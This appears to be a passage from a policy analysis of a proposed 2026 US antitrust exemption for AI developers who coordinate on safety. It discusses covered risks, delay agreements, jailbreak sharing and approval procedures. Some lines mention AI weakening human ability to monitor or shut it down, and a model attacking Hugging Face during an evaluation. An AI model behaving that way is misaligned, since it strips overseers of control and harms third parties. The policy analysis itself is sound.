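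In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This is the coordination that Amodei called legally challenging. Common standards are legally easier, as long as companies use them only to measure. Limits on progress are output restrictions, so companies would need Congress to authorize them. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which is a matter for diplomacy.

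A waiver that covered only safety conversations would not protect any limit the companies then agreed to. The 2026 bill would protect both the conversations and the agreement, so it goes further than the narrow request. News reports did not always distinguish between the two. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described Amodei as seeking permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development.

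Companies that sell their models in Europe could satisfy every condition of an American statute and still have to answer to European competition authorities. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that the companies have nobody there to ask for an equivalent of an American waiver.

In November, Amodei emphasized regulation. His second essay opens by restating the September plan, but it describes the second step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI and doesn't mention the legal difficulty. Amodei then proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of the five is an antitrust waiver. A mandatory speed limit would make a waiver less important, because companies that slow down to obey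 a law do not need an agreement with each other. They would still need protection for any binding limits they agreed on before Congress passed such a law.

### How Washington reacted

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded within days, saying at a Georgetown University event on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Even so, the remarks were the first public sign of how the administration viewed the proposal. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes Ferguson as doubting the companies' sincerity.

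Ferguson was mainly concerned about combining regulation with permission for large companies to cooperate. Regulations can act as barriers to entry, because a large company can afford to comply and a startup may not be able to. If the large companies can also cooperate, customers could lose the benefits of both potential new competitors and rivalry among existing ones. The administration's "moat-digging" charge, which Law360 reported in October, reflects the same suspicion.

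Ferguson's charge fits regulation better than it fits the 2026 bill. A voluntary agreement between OpenAI and Google to delay their models would not stop a startup from releasing one, and the startup may gain customers while they wait. According to Just Security, smaller developers could use the bill's protections too. But Anthropic's Amodei also wants mandatory testing, auditing and speed limits, and if the company succeeded, the bill would operate alongside those rules. A drafter answering Ferguson has to consider how the exemption would work with such rules, including whether it would still be needed.

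Some Republican legislators were hostile as well. Two Republican senators spoke about exemptions on the same day as Ferguson. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, presents their remarks as a rejection of the companies' request, but it is a much weaker source than Godoy's report for Reuters. In any case, the party is divided, because Banks and Latta are also Republicans.

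The timing probably hurt the bill. Its sponsors had presented it in July as a security measure against foreign adversaries and dangerous misuse. By mid-September, the public debate was about whether the richest AI companies should be allowed to slow down together. The delay provision was in the bill from the start, but Amodei's essay made it much harder to treat as a minor detail.

### The defense bill and the position in December 2026

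The sponsors came closest to success through the defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. This goes beyond the Congressional Record for July 13, which shows only that Schiff and Banks had submitted their amendment. But the word "sought" in Gold's headline suggests that the exemption had been dropped from the bill, or was at least in doubt, by September. Gold also wrote that the debate over AI safety had given the effort new significance.

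The separate bill does not appear to have moved far. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee with Banks as its only cosponsor, according to the wtfvote.us tracking page *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). AI companies were still asking Congress and regulators for an exemption in October, and the Chamber of Commerce's experts were debating in November whether there should be one, which suggests that Congress had not settled the matter.

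Congress was still working on the annual defense bill in early December, so supporters had one more chance to add the exemption to legislation that was likely to pass. The separate bill, introduced in July, will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

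## Defining which agreements are covered

Anyone who revives the 2026 bill in the next Congress will probably start from its definitions, which determine whether an agreement gets any protection. A drafter can define protected agreements by the risk they address, what the companies do, or why they do it. The bill requires an agreement to pass all three tests.

### Risk, conduct and purpose

A risk-based definition lists dangers, such as biological weapons, and protects cooperation against them. A short list will omit dangers that nobody foresaw, and a long one starts to include ordinary product quality. In *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute asks the antitrust agencies for a safe harbor that would cover model drift (changes in how a model behaves over time) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents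 as fact). Rivals could usefully share research on both problems. But customers choose between models partly by how often the models hallucinate, so a law that also let companies agree on limits for hallucinations could weaken competition on accuracy.

Naming a risk also does not specify what companies may do about it. Two developers worried about biological weapons could cite that danger to justify either sharing a test or fixing a price.

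Listing the permitted conduct deals with this problem. A judge can usually tell by reading a message whether it contains technical data or business plans. The Department of Justice relied on this distinction for cyber threats in 2014. A drafter can also list what is forbidden. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny a safe harbor to naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers. He would also exclude restraints unrelated to a venture's legitimate goals, unjustified rules that shut others out, and unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information.

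Lists of covered conduct are fairly easy to apply, but they go out of date. A law that protected only "exchanging test results" would not help a company that needed to borrow a rival's engineers to stop a runaway AI agent. Broader wording, such as any "exchange of information", would cover companies sharing their release calendars.

A purpose test adapts better to new kinds of cooperation and excludes agreements that use safety as a pretext, but it still covers a sincere agreement that seriously harms customers. A strict purpose test can also exclude useful agreements, because companies seldom have a single motive. A developer may hold back a model because it fears someone will use it in a biological attack, but it probably also fears lawsuits and bad publicity.

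### The six covered risks

The U.S. Senate text of the bill defines a covered risk as the potential for AI to cause or suffer at least one of the following:

- **Hostile nations.** A "covered nation", or an entity it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- **Weapons.** AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
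- **Critical infrastructure.** AI disrupts such infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, in a way that is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- **Loss of oversight.** AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users, an auditor or the government to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- **Self-improvement.** AI improves AI, largely by itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
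- **Unauthorized access.** AI is vulnerable to theft, tampering or copying that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above or benefits a covered nation.

The term "covered nation" comes from a defense law about magnets, tungsten and tantalum. The U.S. Code (2022) lists North Korea, China, Russia and Iran as covered nations. If Congress changed that list because of a concern about metals, it would also change the antitrust exemption for AI.

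The hostile-nations category covers more than distillation. It includes AI that one of these countries trains or develops for itself, so a Chinese company's model that copied nothing American could qualify if it posed a significant threat to national security. American companies could then describe joint action against a foreign competitor as reducing a covered risk. The category does not cover copying of an American model by a company in a friendly country. That copying counts only as unauthorized access, and only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

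The loss-of-oversight category does not require any resulting harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict access to the model or shut down every copy, so the release arguably fits the category however weak the model is. Developers that sell only closed models could therefore agree never to publish weights and claim to be reducing a covered risk. Some safety researchers would welcome such an agreement, but it could also deprive customers of cheap models they can run themselves.

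The sponsors slightly tightened the self-improvement category by requiring a "substantial" risk of the other harms, where Latta's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives required only a "reasonable risk." Developers already use AI to help build its successors, so the looser test might have covered routine work. The bill does not define critical infrastructure, and its provisions apply to AI of any size, even though its official title mentions frontier models.

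### The meaning of "exclusive purpose"

The bill requires companies to act for an "exclusive purpose", but it allows an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. A company that sends a rival forty pages about a dangerous flaw would probably keep its protection if one sentence promoted a product, and would probably lose it if ten pages did.

Judges can apply this test to a document because they can divide it into parts. Latta's amendment and the Senate amendment in the Congressional Record applied the test to the information or assistance that companies exchange. The bill applies it to the "action", presumably because it now protects agreements to delay. A delay is much harder to divide. If two companies hold back new models for six months and earn more from their old ones in the meantime, the whole six months may serve both safety and profit.

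A court could more easily examine the agreement's terms than search emails to work out how much the extra profit mattered to the people who made the decision. Suppose the companies delay the models that are best at hacking and also a cheap model with no unusual abilities. Safety cannot explain the delay of the cheap model, so a judge could conclude that a substantial part of the agreement had another purpose. A drafter could write this approach into the law by requiring each restriction to be reasonably necessary to reduce the named risk.

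The bill is also unclear about what happens when the parties' motives differ. Each company that claims the exemption must prove its own purpose, but the exemption applies to "2 or more" entities that act for that purpose. If one of two companies was sincere and the other wanted to keep prices up, a plaintiff could argue that the exemption protects neither, because only one entity had the required purpose.

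### The two protected kinds of conduct

The bill protects cooperation through a sharing clause and a delay clause.

Under the sharing clause, two or more non-federal entities may provide or exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the clause covers pooled computing and borrowed engineers as well as warnings. Developers keep their protection when an auditor or university takes part, which avoids the membership problem that farm cooperatives face.

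The delay clause lets the same kinds of entities agree to delay or "otherwise limit" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Naming these stages avoids the dispute that potato growers had over limits on planting. An agreement to test less can improve safety because some tests are themselves dangerous, as when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

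"Otherwise limit" covers much more than delays. The clause sets no maximum length, so companies could agree on a permanent restriction. It might also cover the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. (The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise could violate Section 1, because the other developer would presumably have to agree to the help. Under the delay clause, the two companies could argue that ending competition between them was a way of limiting AI development.

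The clause also does not require the companies signing the agreement to own the restricted AI, so they could agree to limit the use of somebody else's model.

### What the ban on price fixing leaves open

The bill expressly bans price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but the ban limits only the sharing clause. A one-page public summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization under "What Stays Illegal" without mentioning this limit. The only permitted conduct it describes is sharing threat information and assistance. A member of Congress who relied on the summary could easily miss that the bill also protects delays.

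The missing ban probably makes little difference to simple price fixing, because an agreement on prices does not delay or limit AI. It matters more when the companies use a limit on AI to achieve something that the ban would cover:

- One developer agrees to hold back its biology model and another agrees to hold back its hacking model. Each cites a real danger, and each ends up with one field to itself.
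- Several cloud providers agree not to host a startup's open-weight model because people might misuse it. This looks like a boycott, but it also limits the deployment of AI.
- Developers who are negotiating a delay tell each other how much revenue every month would cost them, so that they can divide the burden fairly.

A plaintiff could still argue, often correctly, that such agreements have a commercial purpose. But if the companies were sincere about safety, the plaintiff could not rely on the ban. A court might even infer from the wording that Congress meant to allow market division or boycotts that serve a safety purpose.

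Latta's amendment and the Senate amendment also contained the limit, so it does not look like a last-minute mistake. In CISA 2015, the equivalent ban applies to the whole law. The sponsors may have departed from that model because a delay often raises prices, and a court could read a general ban on price fixing as canceling the protection for delays. Congress could solve this by applying the ban to both clauses and adding that a delay is not price fixing merely because prices rise while it lasts.

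The sponsors also left customer lists and information about future competitive plans out of their ban, although CISA 2015 includes both. Leaving out customer lists helps developers exchange details of suspicious accounts. Leaving out future plans makes it easier for them to discuss unreleased models, but also release dates that have nothing to do with safety.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

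Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, published in 2023, is the most developed proposal for a pause, according to Felstead. It has five steps:

1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
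4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize this. The third column below draws on Felstead's analysis of how current law would treat each one, and the fourth shows how the bill's text would apply.

| Version | What developers promise | Current law | The 2026 bill |
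|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public would press them to stop | Little risk if there is truly no agreement | Sharing clause protects warnings; the pause itself needs no protection |
| Pausing agreement | A joint contract to commission outside tests, report failures to each other and pause | Considerable risk of per se condemnation | Delay clause can protect the pause, after notice |
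| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at every company | Arguable case for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no discretion | Delay clause can protect the pause, after notice |
| Pausing requirements | Nothing to each other; a law or regulation orders the pause | Lawful | No protection needed |

A developer that voluntarily stops work after receiving a warning may believe it has made no agreement and so see no reason to notify the Justice Department. If a jury later infers an agreement from the warnings and the matching pauses, the developer cannot use the delay clause because it never gave notice. Cautious companies might therefore notify the department of agreements they do not think they have made.

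The promise not to publish related research is also a problem, because the delay clause covers limits on seven stages of work and publishing research is not among them. A lawyer could argue that withholding a paper limits other people's development of AI, but Congress should list publication explicitly if it wants to protect this promise.

A standing agreement also fits awkwardly, because a notice must describe the specific risk, and developers cannot know when they sign which test a future model will fail.

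### Whether to protect delays at all

Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Judges can check whether a shared incident report contains prices, but they have much more trouble telling a sincere delay from a cartel's, because in both cases the companies agree to sell less than they could.

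Supporters of the delay clause argue that some dangers require joint action as well as shared warnings. For example, companies might offer new models only to trusted partners at first. Just Security points out that if several companies have comparable models, a foreign rival needs access to only one, so a single company that sells widely can defeat the others' caution. Longer government reviews face a similar problem. The administration settled on a voluntary 30-day review before release, though reports suggested it had earlier considered 90 days. A company that offered the government 90 days by itself could lose customers to competitors that offered 30.

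Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of leading developers, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Their statement is good evidence that people who know the technology are concerned, but weaker evidence for an antitrust exemption, because the government could also provide such tools by regulating the companies or funding better ways to verify a pause.

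One of the better arguments for limiting a safe harbor to information and testing is that regulation could require pauses instead. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Public officials, rather than the companies, would then decide how much danger justifies a pause. But Felstead also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term, so it would do little for companies that discover a danger next month.

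Opponents can also point to the economic stakes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a private agreement between a few developers could affect the savings of millions of people who have no say in it. American companies and policymakers also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, and the delay clause cannot bind Chinese developers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption that was good for competition. This doubt is more convincing for delays, where the statute has to set limits on a restraint of trade, than for technical warnings.

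Congress can separate information and assistance from agreements to delay without much difficulty. The exemption that Felstead quotes from the Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft covered only information and assistance. A statute like that would remove the fear that stops engineers from calling each other, and it would have avoided much of the controversy that followed Amodei's essay. But it would be inadequate in an emergency. If three developers found that their new models could all help design a pandemic virus, they could tell each other but could not safely promise to wait. That possibility justifies a delay clause, but a much narrower one than the 2026 bill contains. The clause could cover only fixed-length delays to the parties' own models in response to a specific capability found in tests.

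### Five cases

These results assume that the companies act in good faith and meet the bill's other conditions.

| Agreement | Likely result under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| Sharing signs of distillation | Protected if the companies suspect a covered nation; otherwise doubtful |
| Sharing a jailbreak | Depends on what the jailbreak makes the model do |
| Common bioweapons test | Protected |
| Common refusal policy for chatbots | Protected for weapons, after notice; unprotected for most other subjects |
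| Joint cap on training compute | Possibly protected, after notice |

The sponsors wrote the bill with distillation in mind. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which one company could mistake for heavy but ordinary use. Comparing accounts across companies might reveal the pattern. The developers may not know at first who controls the accounts, but the sharing clause covers efforts to identify and investigate a risk, so they probably would not lose their protection over an honest mistake. They would have more trouble proving an exclusive purpose, since distillation also threatens their revenue.

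If the developers then agree to cut off the same accounts, whether the agreement is covered could depend on which clause they use. The sharing clause does not permit boycotts. But under the delay clause, they could notify the Justice Department and describe the same agreement as a limit on the use of AI.

A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a chemical weapon clearly relates to a covered risk, while one that only produces insults does not. But an engineer who finds a new jailbreak may not yet know which harmful outputs it can produce, and these may differ between models. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem by classifying the flaw itself. Its information-sharing category, quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, includes jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass safeguards, whatever the attacker's goal. Congress could do the same in the sharing clause with little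 risk to competition, because a jailbreak prompt contains no pricing information.

A shared test of whether models help people make biological weapons is the easiest case, because the developers are exchanging information and assistance to evaluate a listed danger. If they also agree that none of them will release a model that fails, they are limiting releases, so they need the delay clause and must notify the Justice Department first.

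A shared refusal policy restricts what customers can buy even though it delays nothing. If developers agree that their chatbots will not explain how to make a virus more contagious, they can call this a limit on use that reduces a weapons risk. But a vaccine researcher who needs the answer for legitimate work can no longer switch to a less restrictive competitor. If the policy also covers medical advice and sexual content, those parts serve purposes outside the bill. If those parts are substantial, the companies could lose protection for the whole agreement, so they would do better to cover weapons in a separate one.

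A joint cap on training compute, the processing used to build a model, is the most difficult case. The bill covers limits on training, and developers could argue that smaller training runs reduce the risk of dangerous self-improvement. But a cap applies to every ability a model might gain, useful or dangerous, so the companies would struggle to connect it to a specific risk. A cap would also save them a great deal of money. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that investment in chips, data centers and power will reach $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. Saving even a small share of that is hard to dismiss as an insubstantial motive. Chipmakers would have reason to sue because they would lose sales, and they could afford to do so.

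### Harms that the bill omits

The list of risks does not include bias, fraud, invasions of privacy or harm to children. Suppose several developers discover that long conversations can lead their chatbots to encourage self-harm in teenagers. They could probably warn each other lawfully under the rule of reason, but the bill would not protect them unless the problem fell into one of its six categories.

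One reason to leave these harms out is that competition can reduce some of them. A developer can make its chatbot safer for children without waiting for its rivals, and parents may choose it for that reason, although this works badly when parents cannot see the problem. Joint rules on bias would raise a different concern, because a few companies could end up deciding together how most chatbots discuss politics.

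Those objections apply much less to warnings than to agreements about what chatbots may do. Someone who tricks one image generator into producing abusive pictures of children will probably try the same prompts on others, and developers gain little competitive information by sharing those prompts. Congress could add such harms to the sharing clause but not the delay clause.

Once Congress protects warnings about six risks, a cautious lawyer may conclude that warnings about anything else are legally risky. The statute should prevent this reading, but the bill has no provision that does so. A sentence stating that the law does not make any other cooperation unlawful would help.

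### Drafting choices and their errors

The 2026 bill uses the same list of risks for its sharing clause and its delay clause, although mistakes in the two have very different consequences. If the sharing clause is too wide, companies exchange some technical information that they could probably have exchanged anyway, whereas too wide a delay clause may cause customers to lose products and pay more for the ones that remain. A long list for sharing and a short one for delays would therefore make more sense.

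| Drafting choice | Error it invites |
|---|---|
| A closed list of risks | Companies get no help with a danger that Congress did not foresee |
| An open term such as "serious safety risks" | Companies describe ordinary quality problems as safety risks |
| A closed list of protected acts | A useful new form of cooperation falls outside the law |
| An exclusive purpose | Honest companies with mixed motives lose protection |
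| A primary purpose | Companies with commercial motives add a safety rationale |
| Limits on anyone's AI | Companies act together to exclude a competitor's model |
| Limits only on the parties' own AI | Cloud providers cannot jointly refuse to host a stolen model |
| A ban on price fixing that covers delays, with no exception for price effects | A court treats the delay itself as price fixing |

Congress could let an agency add risks to the sharing clause by regulation, which would make a closed list less rigid. Congress should not extend that power to the delay clause, because companies that wanted permission to hold back a product would then have a reason to lobby the agency to add another risk.

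## Choosing between notice, certification and prior approval

Once Congress has chosen which agreements to protect, it has to decide what the government does before the protection begins. The main options are:

- Self-assessment: companies decide for themselves whether they meet the law's conditions, and a court checks only if somebody sues.
- Notice: companies must also tell the government what they plan, but they do not need an answer.
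- Certification: companies ask the government to confirm in writing that their plan meets a standard set by law.
- Prior approval: officials weigh the plan's benefits against its harm to competition and may refuse it.

CISA 2015 and the sharing clause of the 2026 bill both rely on self-assessment, but the bill requires notice for coordinated delays. Congress has set stricter procedures for exporters, shipping lines and drug makers.

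### Notice under the 2026 bill

Under the U.S. Senate text, companies must write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before they begin a delay, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They can start as soon as they have sent the notice, and the Department does not have to reply or approve the delay.

This makes the procedure very fast. Three developers who discover a dangerous ability on a Friday afternoon could hold back their models that evening, and no official could stop them by delaying the paperwork.

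But the notice may tell the Department very little. The bill does not ask for the agreement itself, the test results behind it or an end date. It also has no rule about reporting changes, so the Department might hear nothing more if a three-month delay turned into a year. (A plaintiff could then argue that the extra nine months went beyond the scope that the companies had described.)

The Department may use the notice only to seek an injunction. If the companies are sincere, its antitrust lawyers would have to prove that the delay was likely to make AI more dangerous overall, even though the companies know far more about their own models than the lawyers do. The Department has its ordinary investigative powers, but the bill gives it no technical staff and no new right to demand test results.

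The delay clause may also fail to protect negotiations. Notice isn't due until the delay starts, so the companies can talk for weeks before sending it. If the talks collapse, they will probably never send one, and a plaintiff could argue that the talks were therefore unprotected. Congress could fix this by letting companies file a short notice when they begin to negotiate.

### Certificates for exporters

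The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 lets American companies that compete at home work together on sales abroad, for instance to share shipping costs or fill a large order. They can apply to the Commerce Department for a certificate of review, a government document that gives described conduct limited antitrust protection in advance. According to the U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce*, applicants must show that their plan will not:

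- substantially lessen competition in the United States, or substantially restrain a competitor's exports;
- unreasonably raise, lower or stabilize American prices for the goods or services;
- amount to unfair competition against other exporters;
- include anything likely to bring the exports back for sale in the United States.

Commerce has 90 days to decide, and it can issue a certificate only if the Attorney General agrees. It must publish a notice of the application within ten days. The rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export Trade Certificates of Review* (2021), give the public 20 days to comment. The 90-day period pauses if either department needs more information. If the Attorney General receives a proposed certificate on time and doesn't object by the deadline, the rules treat this as agreement.

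Applicants with an urgent need can ask Commerce to decide within 45 days, but even then it may not issue a certificate until 30 days after it publishes the summary.

Certificate holders must report every year. If either department concludes that the conduct no longer meets the standard, Commerce must revoke or narrow the certificate. The holder first gets a written statement of the problem and 30 days to answer. Revocation takes effect 30 to 90 days after the final decision, which gives companies time to unwind the conduct. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the beginning.

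Few companies apply for export trade certificates. In 2024 the International Trade Administration's *Application for an Export Trade Certificate of Review* counted 69 certificate holders and expected about nine applications a year, each taking 32 hours to prepare. The program cost the government about $100,000 a year. However, some holders are trade associations, so one certificate can cover many companies.

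The certificates' effect is hard to determine. Companies covered by them exported between $10 billion and $15 billion a year from 2001 to 2004, according to *Data on Total U.S. Exports and U.S. Exports Directly Attributable to Certificates*, which officials gave to the Antitrust Modernization Commission. But the officials said it was virtually impossible to work out how much these companies would have exported without them. Certificate holders wrote to the Commission that the program was critically important to them, which is to be expected from companies that chose to apply.

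Congress could copy this procedure for AI, but not the test. Exporters can pass it because most of the cost of their cooperation falls on foreign customers. Developers who agree to hold back their best models from American customers would fail the test's first requirement.

The procedure suits a standing arrangement better, such as a program for testing each other's unreleased models. It also makes an approved amendment to a certificate effective from the day the company applied for it. Under a similar rule, AI developers could add a new partner or a new kind of test immediately, at the risk that the government later rejects the change.

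### Ocean carriers and the waiting period

Ocean carriers that want to coordinate their services or rates file the agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the agreement takes effect 45 days after filing or 30 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register, whichever is later. The antitrust laws then no longer apply to it.

During the waiting period, the Commission checks that the agreement contains the terms the law requires, and it can reject one that does not. To block an agreement because of its effect on competition, the Commission must instead ask a federal court for an injunction and show that the agreement is likely to reduce competition and, as a result, unreasonably cut service or raise costs.

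The Commission can ask for more information, which restarts the 45 days once the carriers have answered. This happened in 2023 to a safety agreement among members of the World Shipping Council. They wanted to set best practices for screening dangerous cargo from July 1, but after the Commission's request the change did not take effect on time. The Commission can also shorten the wait, though never to less than 14 days after publication.

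The Commission explains in the Code of Federal Regulations that the Shipping Act gives carriers more freedom to make agreements, so those agreements need closer monitoring afterwards. Some carriers must therefore keep records and file regular reports. The 2026 bill gives AI developers even more freedom at the start, since they do not have to wait, but it does not require similar reports later.

An AI statute should not copy the Shipping Act's rule that the Commission may not limit an agreement to a fixed term. A delay without an end date is much harder to distinguish from a decision by competitors to stop making a product.

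### Approval for medical countermeasures

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 covers a subject closer to AI safety. It lets companies cooperate on drugs, vaccines and other products against epidemics and attacks, but only with the government present. The U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination* divides the antitrust protection into two stages.

In the first stage, the Secretary of Health and Human Services calls a meeting, chairs it and keeps a complete transcript. The Secretary must tell the Attorney General, the chairman of the FTC and the Secretary of Homeland Security about the topics beforehand, and all three may attend. Companies do not violate antitrust law by taking part in a meeting that follows these rules.

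In the second stage, the Secretary sends any resulting written agreement to the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, with an explanation of why these particular companies need to cooperate. The Attorney General consults the chairman and has 15 business days to decide, plus another 10 if necessary. An exemption takes effect immediately and comes up for renewal after three years. It can never cover an agreement on the product's price, but it can cover limits on production if it does so expressly.

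The Attorney General may approve an agreement only if it has no substantial anticompetitive effect "that is not reasonably necessary for ensuring the availability" of the medical product. This is a much better starting point for AI than the exporters' test, because Congress named a goal other than competition and told the Attorney General to accept the harm to competition that the goal requires. Under an AI version, the Attorney General would ask whether the harm was reasonably necessary to reduce a specific danger, which a court cannot ask under *Professional Engineers*. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies cooperate to supply more of a product, while AI developers would be supplying less.

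It is not clear that any company has ever received one of these exemptions. The law requires regular reports to Congress on how companies use the exemption. According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration and coordination*, it expires on December 31, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. In March 2020, the Department of Justice's *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19* offered to help the health department use the exemption, but the best-documented cooperation of the pandemic relied on other means.

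During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies offered an accelerated business review. Paul, Weiss' *Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations to Combat COVID-19* (2020), a law firm's memo, explained that the agencies would answer health and safety requests within seven days of receiving all the necessary information. Business reviews generally took several months, according to the American Health Law Association. The Department of Justice announced that companies making antibody treatments had used the procedure after promising not to share prices or production costs. So antitrust officials can work quickly when their superiors make something a priority.

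The other route, under the Defense Production Act, was slower. The Act gives companies an antitrust defense if they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved and actively supervises. President Trump authorized such agreements for medical supplies on March 27, 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft on May 19, nearly eight weeks later, and the Attorney General still had to approve it. The government had little practice with the provision, having used it only twice before, according to an Associated Press report cited in Health Law Daily's *Officials Invoking Provision Of Defense Production Act To Shield Companies* (2020). An AI approval procedure would probably be just as unfamiliar when first needed, so officials should rehearse it.

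### Authorization in Australia

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, can authorize agreements that would otherwise be illegal, including cartels. Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification* explains that a 2017 reform left two tests. If the law bans the conduct per se, the ACCC must be satisfied that the public benefit outweighs the harm. If the law bans the conduct only when it harms competition, the ACCC can authorize it on that ground or if satisfied that it would not substantially lessen competition.

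The public benefit can include safety. Australian developers who wanted to delay a model could therefore argue that safety justified restricting competition, an argument the American engineers were not allowed to make.

The full process is slow because it is open to public comment. The ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017) describes a public consultation, a draft decision, sometimes a conference, and a final decision, normally within six months. If the ACCC misses the deadline, the law treats the application as granted.

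In an emergency, the ACCC can grant interim authorization while it considers the case. In March 2020, when shoppers were emptying the shelves, the ACCC took only days to let the large supermarket chains coordinate on keeping groceries in stock, but it did not let them agree on retail prices. Interim authorization is the most useful part of the Australian system for an AI statute because it lets the regulator act quickly and still study the agreement properly.

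### Why Europe stopped asking companies to notify

The European Union ran a filing system on a far larger scale and later abandoned it. From 1962, only the European Commission could exempt an agreement that restricted competition, and companies normally had to notify the agreement first. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated more than 37,000 cases. Companies had good reason to file, because the Commission could not fine them for acting under an agreement while its decision was pending.

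The Commission could make only a few formal decisions a year. It closed most of the other cases informally, often with a "comfort letter" that did not bind the courts. Companies therefore often paid for filings without gaining legal certainty.

The filings did not reveal many cartels either, because companies that secretly fix prices do not notify anyone. In a 1999 white paper, the Commission reported that in 35 years it had banned only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. It wanted to spend its time on serious violations instead. Since May 1, 2004, companies have had to assess their own agreements, and national courts and authorities can also apply the exemption.

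Europe's experience is a strong argument against requiring a filing for every safety exchange, because a few developers could easily send each other thousands of warnings a year. It is a weaker argument against requiring filings for coordinated delays, because only a handful of companies could coordinate a delay and they would probably do so rarely. An agency that received three such filings a year could read them all carefully.

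### An exchange within hours and a delay of months

A stricter procedure can be faster than a more lenient one. The Attorney General must decide on a medical agreement within five weeks, while an exporter may wait three months for a certificate.

| Procedure | Who decides | Test | Time before protection | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (2026 bill, sharing) | The companies; a court if someone sues | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose | None | Protection continues |
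| Notice (2026 bill, delays) | The companies; a court if someone sues | Good faith and an exclusive purpose of reducing risk | None after sending notice | Protection continues |
| Filing and waiting (Shipping Act) | The Maritime Commission, which must persuade a court | Unreasonable loss of service or rise in costs | Usually 45 days | The agreement takes effect |
| Certification (export law) | Commerce, if the Attorney General agrees | Mainly, no substantial harm to American competition | Up to 90 days, and at least 30 after publication | No certificate, though the Attorney General's silence counts as agreement |
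| Approval (2006 medical law) | The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman | Any substantial harm is reasonably necessary to supply the product | Up to 25 business days | No exemption |
| Authorization (Australia) | The ACCC | Public benefit outweighs harm, for conduct banned per se | Normally up to six months; days for interim protection | Authorization after the deadline |

Suppose an engineer discovers that a simple prompt makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and suspects that two rival models have the same flaw. Under self-assessment, the engineer could call both companies the same day. Notice would also work if it took one short email, but many engineers would first have to find a lawyer to write it. The medical procedure would be too slow, because a cabinet secretary would have to call a meeting and alert three other officials. A certificate could help if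 the companies already had one for the whole channel, but it would not cover a startup that nobody had thought to include.

By contrast, developers who agree in January to hold back certain models for several months starting in April have time for either the 45-day wait or the medical law's review. Waiting does little harm, and officials can object before customers lose anything.

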